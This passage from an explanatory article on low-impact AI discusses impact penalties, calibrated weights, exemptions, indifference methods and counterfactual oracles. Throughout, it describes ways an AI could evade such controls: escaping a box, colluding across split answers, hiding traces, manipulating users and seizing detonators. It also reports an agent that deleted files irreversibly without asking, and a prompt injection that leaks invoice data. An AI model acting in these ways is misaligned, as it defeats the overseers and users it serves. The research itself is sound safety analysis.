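Designers could instead set a limit on impact, so that the agent chooses the plan with the highest u among those whose R stays within the limit. A limit can select some plans that no weight can. When the modest plan has an R of 2, any limit from 2 to just under 3 allows it and excludes the drastic plan. Lindner and colleagues note that μ can be understood as the weight at which a penalised agent makes the same choice as an agent with a limit, but no such weight exists in this example.

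The budget has to apply to every possible outcome, not just to the average. With an average budget of 2, an agent could carry out the drastic plan with probability two-thirds and otherwise do nothing. Its expected u would be about 0.67, which is higher than the modest plan's 0.6.

Alexander Turner, who led the work on AUP, compared the two approaches and mostly preferred a weight. A budget doesn't penalise impact below the limit, so an agent with a budget of 2.9 will choose a plan with u = 0.61 and R = 2.9 over one with u = 0.6 and R = 1, nearly tripling its impact for almost no benefit. A weight penalises every unit of impact. Turner also proved that every plan selected by some weight is selected by some budget, and that the plans appear in the same order as designers loosen either restriction. So if some weight selects a plan, and designers can reach that plan by raising the budget without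 the agent first choosing a catastrophic one, they can also reach it safely by lowering the weight.

Turner worked out a condition under which μ has a safe range of known width. It requires four numbers: the smallest impact of any catastrophe, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, and the highest and lowest u among the reasonable plans. Suppose that catastrophes have an R of at least 10, that reasonable plans have an R of at most 1, and that the u of reasonable plans runs from 0.4 to 0.7. Since u can't exceed 1, a catastrophe scores at most 1 − 10μ, so it can't beat doing nothing until μ falls below 0.1. When μ is below 0.3, the best reasonable plan scores more than 0.4, which beats any plan not useful enough to count as reasonable. The AI will therefore do something useful and safe when μ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Designers who lower μ by dividing it by less than three each time can't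 skip this range.

This answers the objection about step size if designers can estimate the four numbers, although Turner accepts that their estimates would be informal. Designers also need a safe starting weight. A weight such as μ = 1 has no special meaning, and it could already be too low if a catastrophe had an R of only 0.5. Turner suggests using the impact of making one paperclip as the unit, and starting with a weight at which even complete success at the task would justify no more than one unit of impact. But the condition depends on catastrophes having a much larger impact than useful plans, which may not be true if being noticed greatly raises the R of every useful plan, as Armstrong and Levinstein fear.

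### Penalties that grow without limit

Armstrong and Levinstein set no upper bound on R, so tiny chances of an extreme impact may dominate the agent's decisions, as with the 1/ρ penalty for detectable traces. Yudkowsky warns that to prevent this, the penalty for ever worse scenarios must not grow faster than their probability shrinks.

Suppose the AI can imagine a series of scenarios, each ten times less likely than the one before but with a hundred times the penalty. If the first adds 0.001 to the expected R, the second adds 0.01, the third 0.1, and so on without end. Together they outweigh anything the AI could gain from its task, since u can't exceed 1. Dividing μ by ten would not help, because the next scenario would restore the same penalty. Yudkowsky adds that an AI might start to consider such scenarios only once it became superhuman. A weight tuned on a weaker version could then stop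 working.

The simplest solution is to cap R, but a cap can make the AI too willing to risk catastrophe. Suppose the cap is 10 and μ is 0.4, so a plan certain to cause a catastrophe receives the maximum penalty of 4. That deters the AI, since u is at most 1. But a plan with a 5% chance of catastrophe and otherwise no impact has an expected penalty of only 0.2. If it is sure to complete the task, it scores 0.8, while the modest plan scores 0.2. Designers have to choose the cap and the weight together, because both affect how much risk of catastrophe the AI will accept to complete its task.

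### Adjusting the weight after each violation

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026), William Overman and Mohsen Bayati proposed adjusting the weight while the agent is working. Their method keeps the form of AUP but replaces its Q-values with scores from several evaluators, such as smaller language models. At each step, every evaluator scores each of the agent's possible actions, including a cautious default. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and the default's. The agent chooses the action with the highest task score after subtracting the penalty multiplied by the weight, μ.

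After the action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means no violation, and updates the weight:

new μ = μ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the violation rate that the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If both are 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises μ by 0.09, and a step without a violation lowers μ by 0.01. Nine steps without a violation therefore offset one violation, which keeps the average near one violation in ten steps. The rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), by Lekeufack and colleagues, which orders decision rules by caution and moves between them to limit the average loss over time.

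Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to any point is at most the target plus a margin inversely proportional to the number of steps. The rise in μ measures how far total losses have exceeded the target. Above a certain weight, the agent always takes the default, which by assumption causes no loss, so μ can't keep rising. The total excess is therefore limited, and dividing it by the number of steps gives the margin. The proof makes no assumption about which situations the agent will meet, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

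The margin can still be large at first. If the agent always takes the default once μ reaches 0.8, and μ starts at 0 with η = 0.1, the margin is 9 percentage points after 100 steps and 0.9 percentage points after 1,000. The margin also depends on how well the evaluators distinguish harmful actions from the default. Suppose a harmful action scores 5 points higher on the task than the default. If the evaluators' scores for the two differ by a total of 10, μ = 0.5 is enough to rule the harmful action out. If they differ by only 0.1, μ has to reach 50, which could take more than 500 violations with a target of 10%.

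Overman and Bayati tested the method on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure in which the player chooses from about five actions at each step. The game is part of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests whether agents behave ethically while pursuing rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored how well each action served the task, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluated the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

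| Setting | Violations | Highest μ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

With a target of 10%, the agent committed about half as many violations as without a penalty and kept about nine-tenths of the reward (49.0, compared with 54.0). The rewards have reported uncertainties of 7 to 13 points, so this difference may be noise. The reward fell more in a second game, *Pendragon Rising*, where the same target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2% and the reward by about a quarter. In a separate test on code editing, weaker evaluators also kept a stronger model's violation rate close to the chosen targets.

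A gridworld experiment compared the method with AUP at a fixed weight. The agent had to reach a goal without harming animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter. At nearly the same overall violation rate, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. In sample runs, the agent with the adjustable weight caused less harm in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), when it explored almost twice as many cells. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since each step in winter puts fewer animals at risk. The winter result also shows that the rule pushes violations up towards the target, because μ keeps falling until a violation occurs.

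The three plans from earlier show why this matters for catastrophes. Suppose the AI chooses among them at every step, μ starts at 1, and only the drastic plan counts as a violation. With α and η both at 0.1, μ falls by 0.01 per step. The AI does nothing for about forty steps and then follows the modest plan for about forty more. When μ drops below 0.2, it carries out the drastic plan. The violation raises μ by 0.09, so the AI returns to the modest plan for about nine steps before choosing the drastic one again. The long-run violation rate is what the designers asked for. That rate may be acceptable if the drastic plan is a lie in a text adventure, but not if it is a takeover. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method controls a long-run rate and suits extremely rare catastrophes less well, so they recommend monitoring individual actions too.

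The default also has to be harmless, or raising the weight won't stop the losses. In the text games, the default was whichever action had the fewest labelled violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the default scored 0% by definition. An AI driving a car or deflecting an asteroid may have no harmless default.

The rule also requires someone to observe the violations. Overman and Bayati show that the rule tolerates delays of limited length and random errors that average out. But if the labels consistently miss some of the harm, the true loss can stay above the target indefinitely. People can also check only a limited number of items. In a discussion on Arbital, Yudkowsky gave the example of ten checkers who each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day. Together they can examine 440 items, so they would miss a catastrophic act that ranked 1,000th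 on their list of concerns.

Finally, the violation label is a human judgement of harm. The games' labels cover thirteen categories, including killing, deception, betrayal and stealing. The benchmark's creators chose the categories, and a Claude model applied them during the experiment. Low-impact penalties were supposed to avoid this kind of judgement. Calibration requires less than a definition of harm, because someone only has to recognise harm in particular cases, which people can often do even when the concept is hard to define. But if the AI causes a kind of harm that none of the categories covers, the rule counts the step as clean and lowers the weight.

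## Exempting an intended effect from the penalty

Saving the planet from the asteroid is one of the largest changes an AI could make, so a penalty weight low enough to permit it may permit other changes just as large. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore try to leave the intended effect out of the penalty R. This works only if designers can specify the effect without also exempting effects they don't want.

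### One wire to the laser

*Reduced impact AI* works out an exemption for the comet. The AI sits in a closed room with enough tools to leave if it wants to, and sends its message, O, to the laser down a single wire. After an hour, the operators wipe its memory and shake the room, so that the room's contents don't show whether it ever ran. The penalty uses the undetectability measure, in which a hypothetical reasoner looks for traces of the AI fifty years later. But the reasoner now knows the message from the start:

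P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, Õ, B)

S is the data from the future, B is what was known before the AI started, and Õ is the same message from another source. A ratio close to 1 now means the AI left no trace beyond the message.

Armstrong and Levinstein add O to their coarse-graining measure in the same way. Suppose the planet has a 99% chance of survival with the correct coordinates and none without them. R is 0.99 without the exemption. The exemption changes the baseline to a world where the AI is off but the same coordinates arrive by chance. The planet's chance of survival is also 99% there, so R is 0. If the AI also seizes every observatory to refine its answer, R goes back up to 0.99, because the coordinates alone would not have caused the seizure.

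For this to work, the coordinates must have some chance of arriving when the AI is off. Otherwise, calculating the baseline would mean dividing by zero, as it would if the AI were certain to start. Armstrong therefore connects the wire to a noisy gas, which types out a random message, almost always gibberish, if the switch-on signal fails. A commenter calculated that the chance of getting one particular 100-byte message is about 1 in 10²⁴¹, but any chance above zero is enough to define the comparison.

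Daniel Dewey noticed a flaw in an earlier version, which had O on both sides of the ratio. Suppose you find sensible coordinates on the wire and know that the switch-on signal failed. You would conclude that something else, such as a cosmic ray, had turned the AI on, because that is far more likely than the gas producing the message. Even if the chance of that were only 1 in 10³⁰, it would be 10²¹¹ times more likely. The baseline would then contain a running AI, so a takeover could happen on both sides of the comparison without affecting the ratio. Õ fixes this by specifying that the gas produced the message. Armstrong and Levinstein's 2015 formulas again have O on both sides, so they need the same correction.

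The commenter who did the calculation doubted that naming the gas was enough. The AI might think it more likely that a sufficiently powerful being was controlling the chaotic gas than that a 1 in 10²⁴¹ coincidence had occurred. It might decide that it was in a simulation containing only its immediate surroundings, and so not care about destroying the rest of the world. The commenter suggested asking a series of yes-or-no questions instead. The gas would get each one right half the time, so the AI would need no exotic explanation. But a commenter elsewhere in the discussion warned that AIs answering separate parts of a problem could collude to combine their short answers into one long message.

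### What can still go wrong through the wire

If the penalty works, the AI can influence the world only through its message. Armstrong calls this an AI with no "back channels" rather than a true low-impact AI. One commenter asked why this was better than locking an AI in a box with one wire coming out. Armstrong conceded that, for the moment, it differed little from a very well-made box. But the builders of a box have to think of every leak, including sound, radio waves, undiscovered physics and guards who take bribes, so a smarter AI is more likely to get out. An AI motivated to have no other effects will look for the leaks itself, and will do so better if it is smarter.

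The message itself is still dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, warn that most AIs built only to answer questions will be motivated to gain control by manipulating users through their answers. Even laser coordinates give the AI some room to do this. One commenter suggested that the AI could shrink the comet and steer the remainder into a city. The AI could also aim the laser at its own switch. Once restarted, it might conclude that X had not turned it on, and that the penalty therefore did not apply to it. R would not register either plan, because the same coordinates from the gas would have had the same effect.

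Operators can narrow the channel, for example by accepting only a few digits and ignoring variations in timing. Armstrong also considered applying a reduced penalty to effects that pass through the channel. But that penalty would also apply to saving the planet, so the designers would again have to find a weight that permits the rescue but prevents harmful effects.

Armstrong had argued that an AI could not act freely for 49 years and then tidy up before the check, partly because light would already have carried the evidence into space. The exemption weakens this argument. The commenter who had raised the objection suggested that the AI could choose coordinates that turned the comet into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth. The dust would hide the planet from the rest of the universe, so the AI would only have to tidy up the Earth. The dust would also carry no penalty, because it is an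 effect of the message. Armstrong said he would have to think about this more. The commenter also proposed starting the checks an hour after the AI was switched on, which would leave it less time. Armstrong had chosen fifty years so that all traces of the room's contents would fade, but he accepted that the check could come sooner if the operators destroyed them thoroughly.

### Conditioning on an announcement

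Armstrong tried a different approach in *The AI, the best human advisor* (2015). A sensible message is a problem because it shows that the AI was on, so he put another possible author in the box to write a message if the AI did not. This author could be a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular person's brain) or a human volunteer prepared to die or take amnesia pills afterwards. A sensible message would then be unsurprising, and designers would not have to exempt it. But an AI with a strong enough penalty would write whatever the other author would have written.

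To get better advice, Armstrong exempts the result of the advice from the penalty. Suppose the operators want to make ten million dollars in a year. The emulation might have a 0.1% chance of giving advice that achieves this, while the AI is almost certain to succeed. The penalty now compares only worlds in which the operators made the money, and depends on whether anything else in those worlds shows that the AI was on. Hidden code that starts a takeover would show this, because even a very lucky human adviser would almost never write it.

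*Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (Armstrong, 2015) replaces the emulation with something simpler. The operators have a list of a thousand stocks and ask which will rise the most in the coming year. If the AI is off, a program picks one at random, so its chance of success is exactly 1 in 1,000. Armstrong and Levinstein use the same example. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the operators announce it, and the penalty assumes this announcement, A, on both sides:

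R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A)|

If the AI can identify the winning stock nine times out of ten, switching it on raises the probability of A from 0.001 to 0.9. This adds nothing to R, because both sides of the comparison already assume A. If the AI made its stock win by sabotaging the other 999 companies, R would be large, because a lucky random pick involves no sabotage. The AI can therefore make success more likely only in ways that leave the world looking as it would after a lucky guess. Armstrong and Levinstein call it a "probability pump".

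They condition on the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. Making the announcement the AI's goal would be very dangerous, since the AI could forge it or force the operators to make it. But a condition only has to be a good sign of success in worlds where the AI is off, and in those worlds people will normally announce that the advice was good only if it was. A world with a forged announcement and a bankrupt investor would look nothing like them, so the AI would be penalised for bringing it about.

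The formula doesn't cover worlds in which the announcement never comes. Suppose the AI seizes the exchange, fixes the price of its stock and kills everyone. Nobody is left to announce anything, except in rare cases where the takeover fails before doing any damage. R covers only those cases, which look normal, so the penalty is almost zero. If u depends only on the recorded price, the AI still gets the maximum score. Designers could fix this by making the same comparison for worlds without the announcement, so that the AI's failures would also have to resemble those of the random picker.

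Conditioning on a result also requires that the result not be too unlikely without the AI. Armstrong suggests a minimum probability of about 1 in 10,000, because very unlikely results tend to come about in odd ways. In the asteroid example, if a random aim has a one-in-a-trillion chance of working, then in most worlds where the planet survives without the AI, something stranger than a lucky aim may have saved it, such as a second AI that nobody knew about. The real AI could then do whatever the second one might have done without penalty. The method would suit the asteroid better if astronomers had already narrowed the aim to a thousand candidates.

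Armstrong adds that the goal itself must not have too large an impact, or the AI could hide other effects inside it. The advice can also be harmful even if a person might have given it. One commenter noted that a clever human could make the operators rich by causing a market crash or a civil war. Allowing less likely results makes the advice more effective, but also makes such outcomes more likely.

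Christiano proposed a more direct arrangement. The operators leave the AI off 1% of the time, and another 1% of the time they run it and shred its answer. The AI is penalised if a hypothetical observer could tell these two cases apart, since that would mean it had affected the world other than through its answer. In a further 2% of cases, an evaluator sees either the AI's answer or a human's before the operators shred both, and the AI is penalised if the evaluator can tell which it was. The operators use the AI's answer in the remaining 96% of cases. This version doesn't require anyone to sit in a box or take amnesia pills, and it isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. But it trains the AI to imitate a human, so the operators would still need a way to get better answers than a human's.

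### Pink paint

The comet and stock examples both involve an AI that sends a short message. Yudkowsky considered an AI that acts directly in the world and has to paint every car pink. The owners will notice, and the AI should not prevent this by interfering with their eyesight. Similarly, an AI that cures cancer should not kill people to keep the death rate where it was. It should also let hospitals lose income and the population grow.

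The obvious rule, exempting everything that follows from completing the task, exempts too much. Suppose the AI uses paint made of self-replicating nanomachines, which turn the cars pink and then consume everything nearby. That destruction also follows from painting the cars, so the rule exempts it. Lindner and colleagues' suggestion of protecting whatever lies downstream of the goal in a causal graph has the same problem, since both the owners' surprise and the spreading nanomachines are downstream of the paint.

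People can easily tell the two cases apart because they object to being eaten but not to owners noticing their cars. Yudkowsky objects that this is a distinction between good and bad effects. If the AI needs this distinction, designers lose the simplicity that made them choose "low impact" over "low badness".

Yudkowsky tentatively suggested comparing the AI's method with other ways of doing the task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead its owner to notice, but very few lead to a plague of nanomachines. The penalty could therefore apply only to consequences that are unusual for the task. However, designers would need some way of counting the ways to do a task. If every possible design of nanomachine counts as a separate way of painting a car, the dangerous ways may outnumber the ordinary ones. Some typical consequences may also be worth avoiding. An AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant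 should try to release no radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would release some.

Conditioning on a result is one way of counting, because it weights each way of getting the result by how likely it is when the AI is off. If the task is to paint one car, ordinary painters do this all the time, so the AI would have to leave the world much as they do. This method works less well if the task is to paint every car in the world. If that happened without an AI, it might be because a dictator had ordered it, and the AI could then behave like the dictator.

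Designers could also list the consequences they are willing to accept. Yudkowsky thought this might be practical if each task had only a few. For a cancer cure, the list might include patients noticing that they feel better, and more people being alive and using resources. The AI would minimise all other effects. Designers would have to write a new list for each task, and an AI that plans across several tasks might try to influence what they put on it.

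### Asking people to approve the large effects

As a fallback, Yudkowsky suggested using the measure only to decide which effects to ask the operators about. The AI would list the effects of its plan from largest to smallest, and the operators would approve or reject them. The measure would no longer have to distinguish good effects from bad ones, as long as it never missed a large effect that the operators didn't know about.

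Current AI agents don't reliably ask for approval on their own. In one test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all and reported success, without asking for confirmation or mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. A separate measure of impact could have stopped the agent before the deletion, however it interpreted its instructions.

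But people also approve things they shouldn't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Malicious text in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the request gives no sign of a problem.

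They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
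| The same information, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the problem depended on a chain of steps, they approved 7 out of 30 with either the log or the spelled-out consequence.

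An automatic monitor that tracked where each file's contents had come from did better in a separate test. Blocking the actions it flagged reduced one agent's unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. But the monitor compared each action with restrictions the user had written down. An impact measure has no such restrictions, and one email to an auditor would come near the bottom of a list of effects sorted by size.

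A commenter on Arbital proposed that the AI learn to predict which changes people would call important, instead of relying on a hand-defined measure. The commenter argued that a system able to learn what a "big change" is could use that concept to help predict importance. If 1% of big changes are important, the system should predict at least as well as if it gave every big change a 1% chance of being important.

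That guarantee is weak when people have little time for checking. Suppose a plan involves 10,000 big changes, of which 100 are important, and the system gives each a 1% chance of being important. Yudkowsky's team of ten checkers, who can examine 440 items a day between them, would find only four or five of the important ones on the first day. A better predictor would rank more of them near the top. But Yudkowsky worried that a learned predictor could fail once the AI became capable of things that were not in the training data, and that nobody would know in advance where it would fail. So he still wanted an explicit definition of low impact, even if only to choose what people should check.

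## Splitting a task between AIs with conditional objectives

An exemption allows a large effect only because someone has specified that effect. Armstrong thought this was a bit of a cheat, and in 2015 he suggested splitting the job of aiming the laser between two AIs instead. Each AI supplies one coordinate and acts as if the other AI were off, although both know that the other is almost certainly on. The laser misses if it has only one coordinate, so each answer has a low impact on its own.

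The scheme gives each AI a conditional objective, meaning a task and a penalty that count only if a stated event occurs. It therefore requires an AI to act as if something false were true while still holding true beliefs.

### Acting on a belief the AI doesn't hold

Let E be a very unlikely event that the AI can't influence. The designers give the AI a utility equal to some constant C in every world where E doesn't happen, and equal to u in every world where it does. The expected utility of an action a is then

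P(¬E) · C + P(E) · u(a)

where u(a) is the expected value of u if E happens and the AI takes action a. The first term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The second multiplies u(a) by a number that is also the same for every action. The AI therefore picks whatever would be best if E happened, however unlikely E is. Suppose E has a one-in-a-million chance, C is 5, and two actions would score 0.9 and 0.4 if E happened. Their totals are 4.9999959 and 4.9999954. The difference is tiny, but nothing else distinguishes the two actions.

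This method is called indifference. The AI's utility is constant in some worlds, so it acts only for the sake of the others. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains it with a bet on a coin. Someone convinced that the coin will land tails would bet on tails at any odds. So would an agent that knows the coin is fair but gets the same fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't change that reward. The paper proves that the two always behave alike, provided the agent can't influence the coin.

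The main example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A human checks the ID of one person in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts a point from the robot for making it. Half the crowd are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether someone is an adult two times in three. Giving a wristband to someone who looks underage is worth about 0.99 points to the robot, and withholding it is worth nothing, so the robot gives everybody one. If the reward is instead constant whenever the human doesn't check, only the checked cases affect the robot's choice. In those cases, giving that wristband is worth 1/3 − 2/3, or −1/3 of a point, so the robot withholds it, even though it still knows that checks are rare.

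In *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong treats indifference as the extreme case of a general exchange between probabilities and utilities. Suppose one action's utility is 3 higher than another's if E happens and 2 lower if it doesn't. If the odds of E are 1 to 2, the first action is worse by 1/3 on average. Doubling the odds in the AI's mind would make it better by 1/2, while leaving the odds alone and doubling the utilities in worlds with E would make it better by 2/3. The two margins differ by a factor that is the same for any pair of actions, so the AI makes the same choices either way. Armstrong prefers to change the utilities, which requires no false beliefs, because false beliefs are dangerous and an AI that keeps learning may correct them.

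If the AI can influence E, its behaviour depends on C, the utility it gets if E doesn't happen. Suppose the AI can get at most 1 if E happens. It will try to prevent E if C is 5, and to bring E about if C is 0. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already addressed this problem for an AI whose overseer has a detonator. Normally the AI would have a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong removes that reason by adjusting the utility of the worlds with an explosion until they are worth as much, on average, as the worlds without one. The adjustment relies on the AI's own probability estimates, so designers can't just add it from outside. It also has to hold in every situation that could arise before the event. For example, if somebody the AI dislikes bets on the event, the AI may again prefer one outcome. Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement as the event, because its probability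 stays fixed.

### A hundred digits through a noisy gas

Armstrong's physical example uses a wire through a noisy gas, like the one that defines the baseline. The wire carries a 100-digit binary code that switches on a second AI. Any other code makes the second AI erase itself. Very rarely, the gas replaces the signal with 100 random digits, which Armstrong calls a thermodynamic miracle. The first AI's utility is constant unless that happens.

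The operators send the correct code. The first AI expects it to arrive, but its objective counts only worlds where the digits are random, and in those worlds the chance that they match the code is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. The first AI therefore plans as if the second AI will be absent.

Once the code arrives intact, the only worlds that still count are those in which the gas erased the code and then, by chance, wrote the same code again. The first AI acts as if this had happened, although the signal simply went through. Armstrong calls this a "false thermodynamic miracle". From then on, the first AI treats the second as running and changes its plans accordingly.

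The AI prepares even though it expects to abandon the preparations, because it chooses its actions for the worlds that count towards its objective. If the gas interferes with probability ε, the worlds that count and in which the preparations are useful have a total probability of almost ε, while those that count and in which the AI has to change course have a total probability of ε/2¹⁰⁰.

Armstrong also describes a version without gas. A predictor runs the AI to find the probability it assigns to each 100-digit sequence, and sends the least likely one, taking the first in numerical order if there is a tie. If the AI assigns a sequence a higher probability, the predictor is less likely to send it, so the AI has to assign them all the same probability. The operators, who know the rule, can expect a row of zeros. Armstrong trusted the gas more, since the AI might find a way around a computational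 restriction.

### Alice, Bob and the asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein call the two AIs Alice and Bob. Event X switches Alice on and event Y switches Bob on. Alice's utility is

C if Bob is on, and u − μR if Bob is off

Here u is 1 if Alice outputs the correct x-coordinate and 0 otherwise. R compares the world with Alice on and Bob off to the world with both off. Bob has the same objective with the roles reversed and supplies the y-coordinate.

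To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each AI has a one-in-a-million chance of staying off, in which case the laser receives a random number for the missing coordinate. The laser hits the asteroid one time in 10,000 if one coordinate is right and the other is random, and practically never if neither is right. Let μ be 100, and assume that the coordinates' only impact is the change in the planet's chance of survival.

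| Alice's plan | u | R if Bob is off | Total if Bob is off | Total if Bob is on, without indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the correct x | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | about −99 |
| Seize the observatories to double-check x | 1 | 0.5 | −49 | about −99 |

An ordinary low-impact AI would say nothing, because in the last column, where Bob helps, its answer would save the planet and R would be about 1. Alice gets C in all those worlds whatever it does, so its choice depends only on the previous column. In that column the y-coordinate is random, so giving the correct x-coordinate almost certainly achieves nothing. The answer therefore counts as low impact, and Alice gives it. Bob reasons in the same way about y.

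The probability that both AIs are on is 0.999998. When both are on, the laser gets two correct coordinates and hits the asteroid, so the plan fails about twice in a million times if the AIs calculate correctly and the laser works.

The split also makes the penalty weight much easier to set. Alice will give the coordinate at any μ below 10,000, and any μ above 2 makes seizing the observatories worse than doing nothing. A single AI asked for both coordinates would save the planet only if μ were below 1, and at that weight the penalty wouldn't deter it from seizing the observatories as well.

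Armstrong and Levinstein add that the penalty still rules out harm by either AI, such as escaping or hiding something dangerous in a coordinate. If Alice escaped, the world would change greatly even with Bob off, and R would include that change. A harmful aim that depends on both coordinates would not be penalised, but Alice would gain nothing by choosing it, because Alice's utility is constant whenever Bob's coordinate arrives.

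### Keeping the missing coordinate missing

One commenter thought the weak point was Alice's confidence that the laser would miss, since the laser might get the right y-coordinate some other way. The numbers above allow for luck. But suppose astronomers who had the correct x could work out y themselves one time in ten. The correct x would then have an R of 0.1 and a penalty of 10, so Alice would say nothing. This failure is safe in that Alice does no harm, but the asteroid would still hit.

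The operators are the most likely source of a second answer, since they may respond to a failed start by trying again, as *Humans get different counterfactuals* warns. If they would restart Bob, the correct x would save the planet in exactly the worlds where Alice needs it to do nothing. Armstrong's *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* notes a similar problem when people want to change an AI's goals. An AI made indifferent to the change in this way may have to base its plans on the odd world in which people have tried and failed to change its goals, and are now panicking, trying again or trying to shut it down.

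Armstrong's first version of the asteroid scheme suggests a remedy. In that version, Bob runs normally, and the rare event is that noise scrambles its output. If the scrambling happens just before the laser fires, and there is no time for a second shot, nobody can supply the right number.

### Splitting a yes-or-no answer

Most tasks don't divide as neatly as an aim, which splits into two numbers that are each useless without the other. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal found a way to divide even a yes-or-no question, which seems indivisible because an AI that supplies less than the full answer leaves the operators unsure. The method uses the XOR operation, which gives 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they are the same.

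Let Q be the true answer to the operators' question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The operators also choose an unrelated yes-or-no puzzle that the AIs can solve but people can't, and its answer is H. Both answers to the puzzle should be equally likely in advance, and neither should matter to anyone. Alice outputs Q XOR H, and Bob outputs H. Each acts as if the other's output will be a coin flip. The operators XOR the two outputs to recover Q.

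| Q | H | Alice's output | Bob's output | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column always equals Q. If Bob's output is a coin flip, the combined answer is random whether Alice is on or off, so Alice's digit has no effect on what the operators do. No one can learn Q from Alice's digit alone without knowing H. Longer answers need one puzzle per binary digit, so in principle the method can divide any message.

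The puzzles have to stay unsolved for the whole period that the penalty covers. If someone could solve them next year, perhaps with another AI, Alice's output would reveal Q then, and Alice would have to count the consequences. Armstrong called the idea an interesting generalisation and thought the next step was to let the AIs interact more with the world.

### Whether one AI would do

Another commenter asked why Armstrong needed two AIs. If designers can make an AI act as if something false were true, they don't need the trick with the coordinates. If they can't, a clever AI will see through the trick. Armstrong answered that low impact and false belief together can replace a hard concept. That explains why he wanted to combine them, but not why he needed a second AI. A single AI could supply both coordinates and act only for the sake of worlds in which noise destroys its message. In those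 worlds even a perfect answer changes nothing, so the impact penalty would permit it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, develop a very similar design, which they call a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic checker then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

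R = I · S(F, o)

Here R is a reward, not an impact penalty. I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S scores the answer's accuracy. A suitable score is −(F − o)², which an agent maximises on average by answering with its actual expected value of F. If F is equally likely to be 10 or 20, answering 15 gives an average score of −25, and answering 10 gives −50. An answer that manipulated its readers into releasing the oracle would earn no reward, because the oracle gets none if anyone reads its answer.

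They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a prediction, the company made a fixed profit. If the public saw it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network learned, as intended, to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions. Its error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the public ones, because in this case publishing a prediction changed the profit.

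For the asteroid, that difference is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acts on them. The operators could ask where the asteroid will be a moment before the laser is due to fire. A telescope could check the answer, and the laser couldn't yet have affected the asteroid's position.

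The oracle needs no measure of impact, so it avoids most of the difficulties that R creates for Alice and Bob. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show that nothing that happens in the actual world affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world through its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, however, that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers and can't tamper with the checker. Alice's penalty, by contrast, is supposed to remove her motive to leave the box. The oracle is also limited to questions whose answers the checker can score without anyone reading them. To score an answer about whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure. If the right aim depends on an unknown quirk of the laser, knowing the asteroid's position isn't enough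 to score an answer about where to aim.

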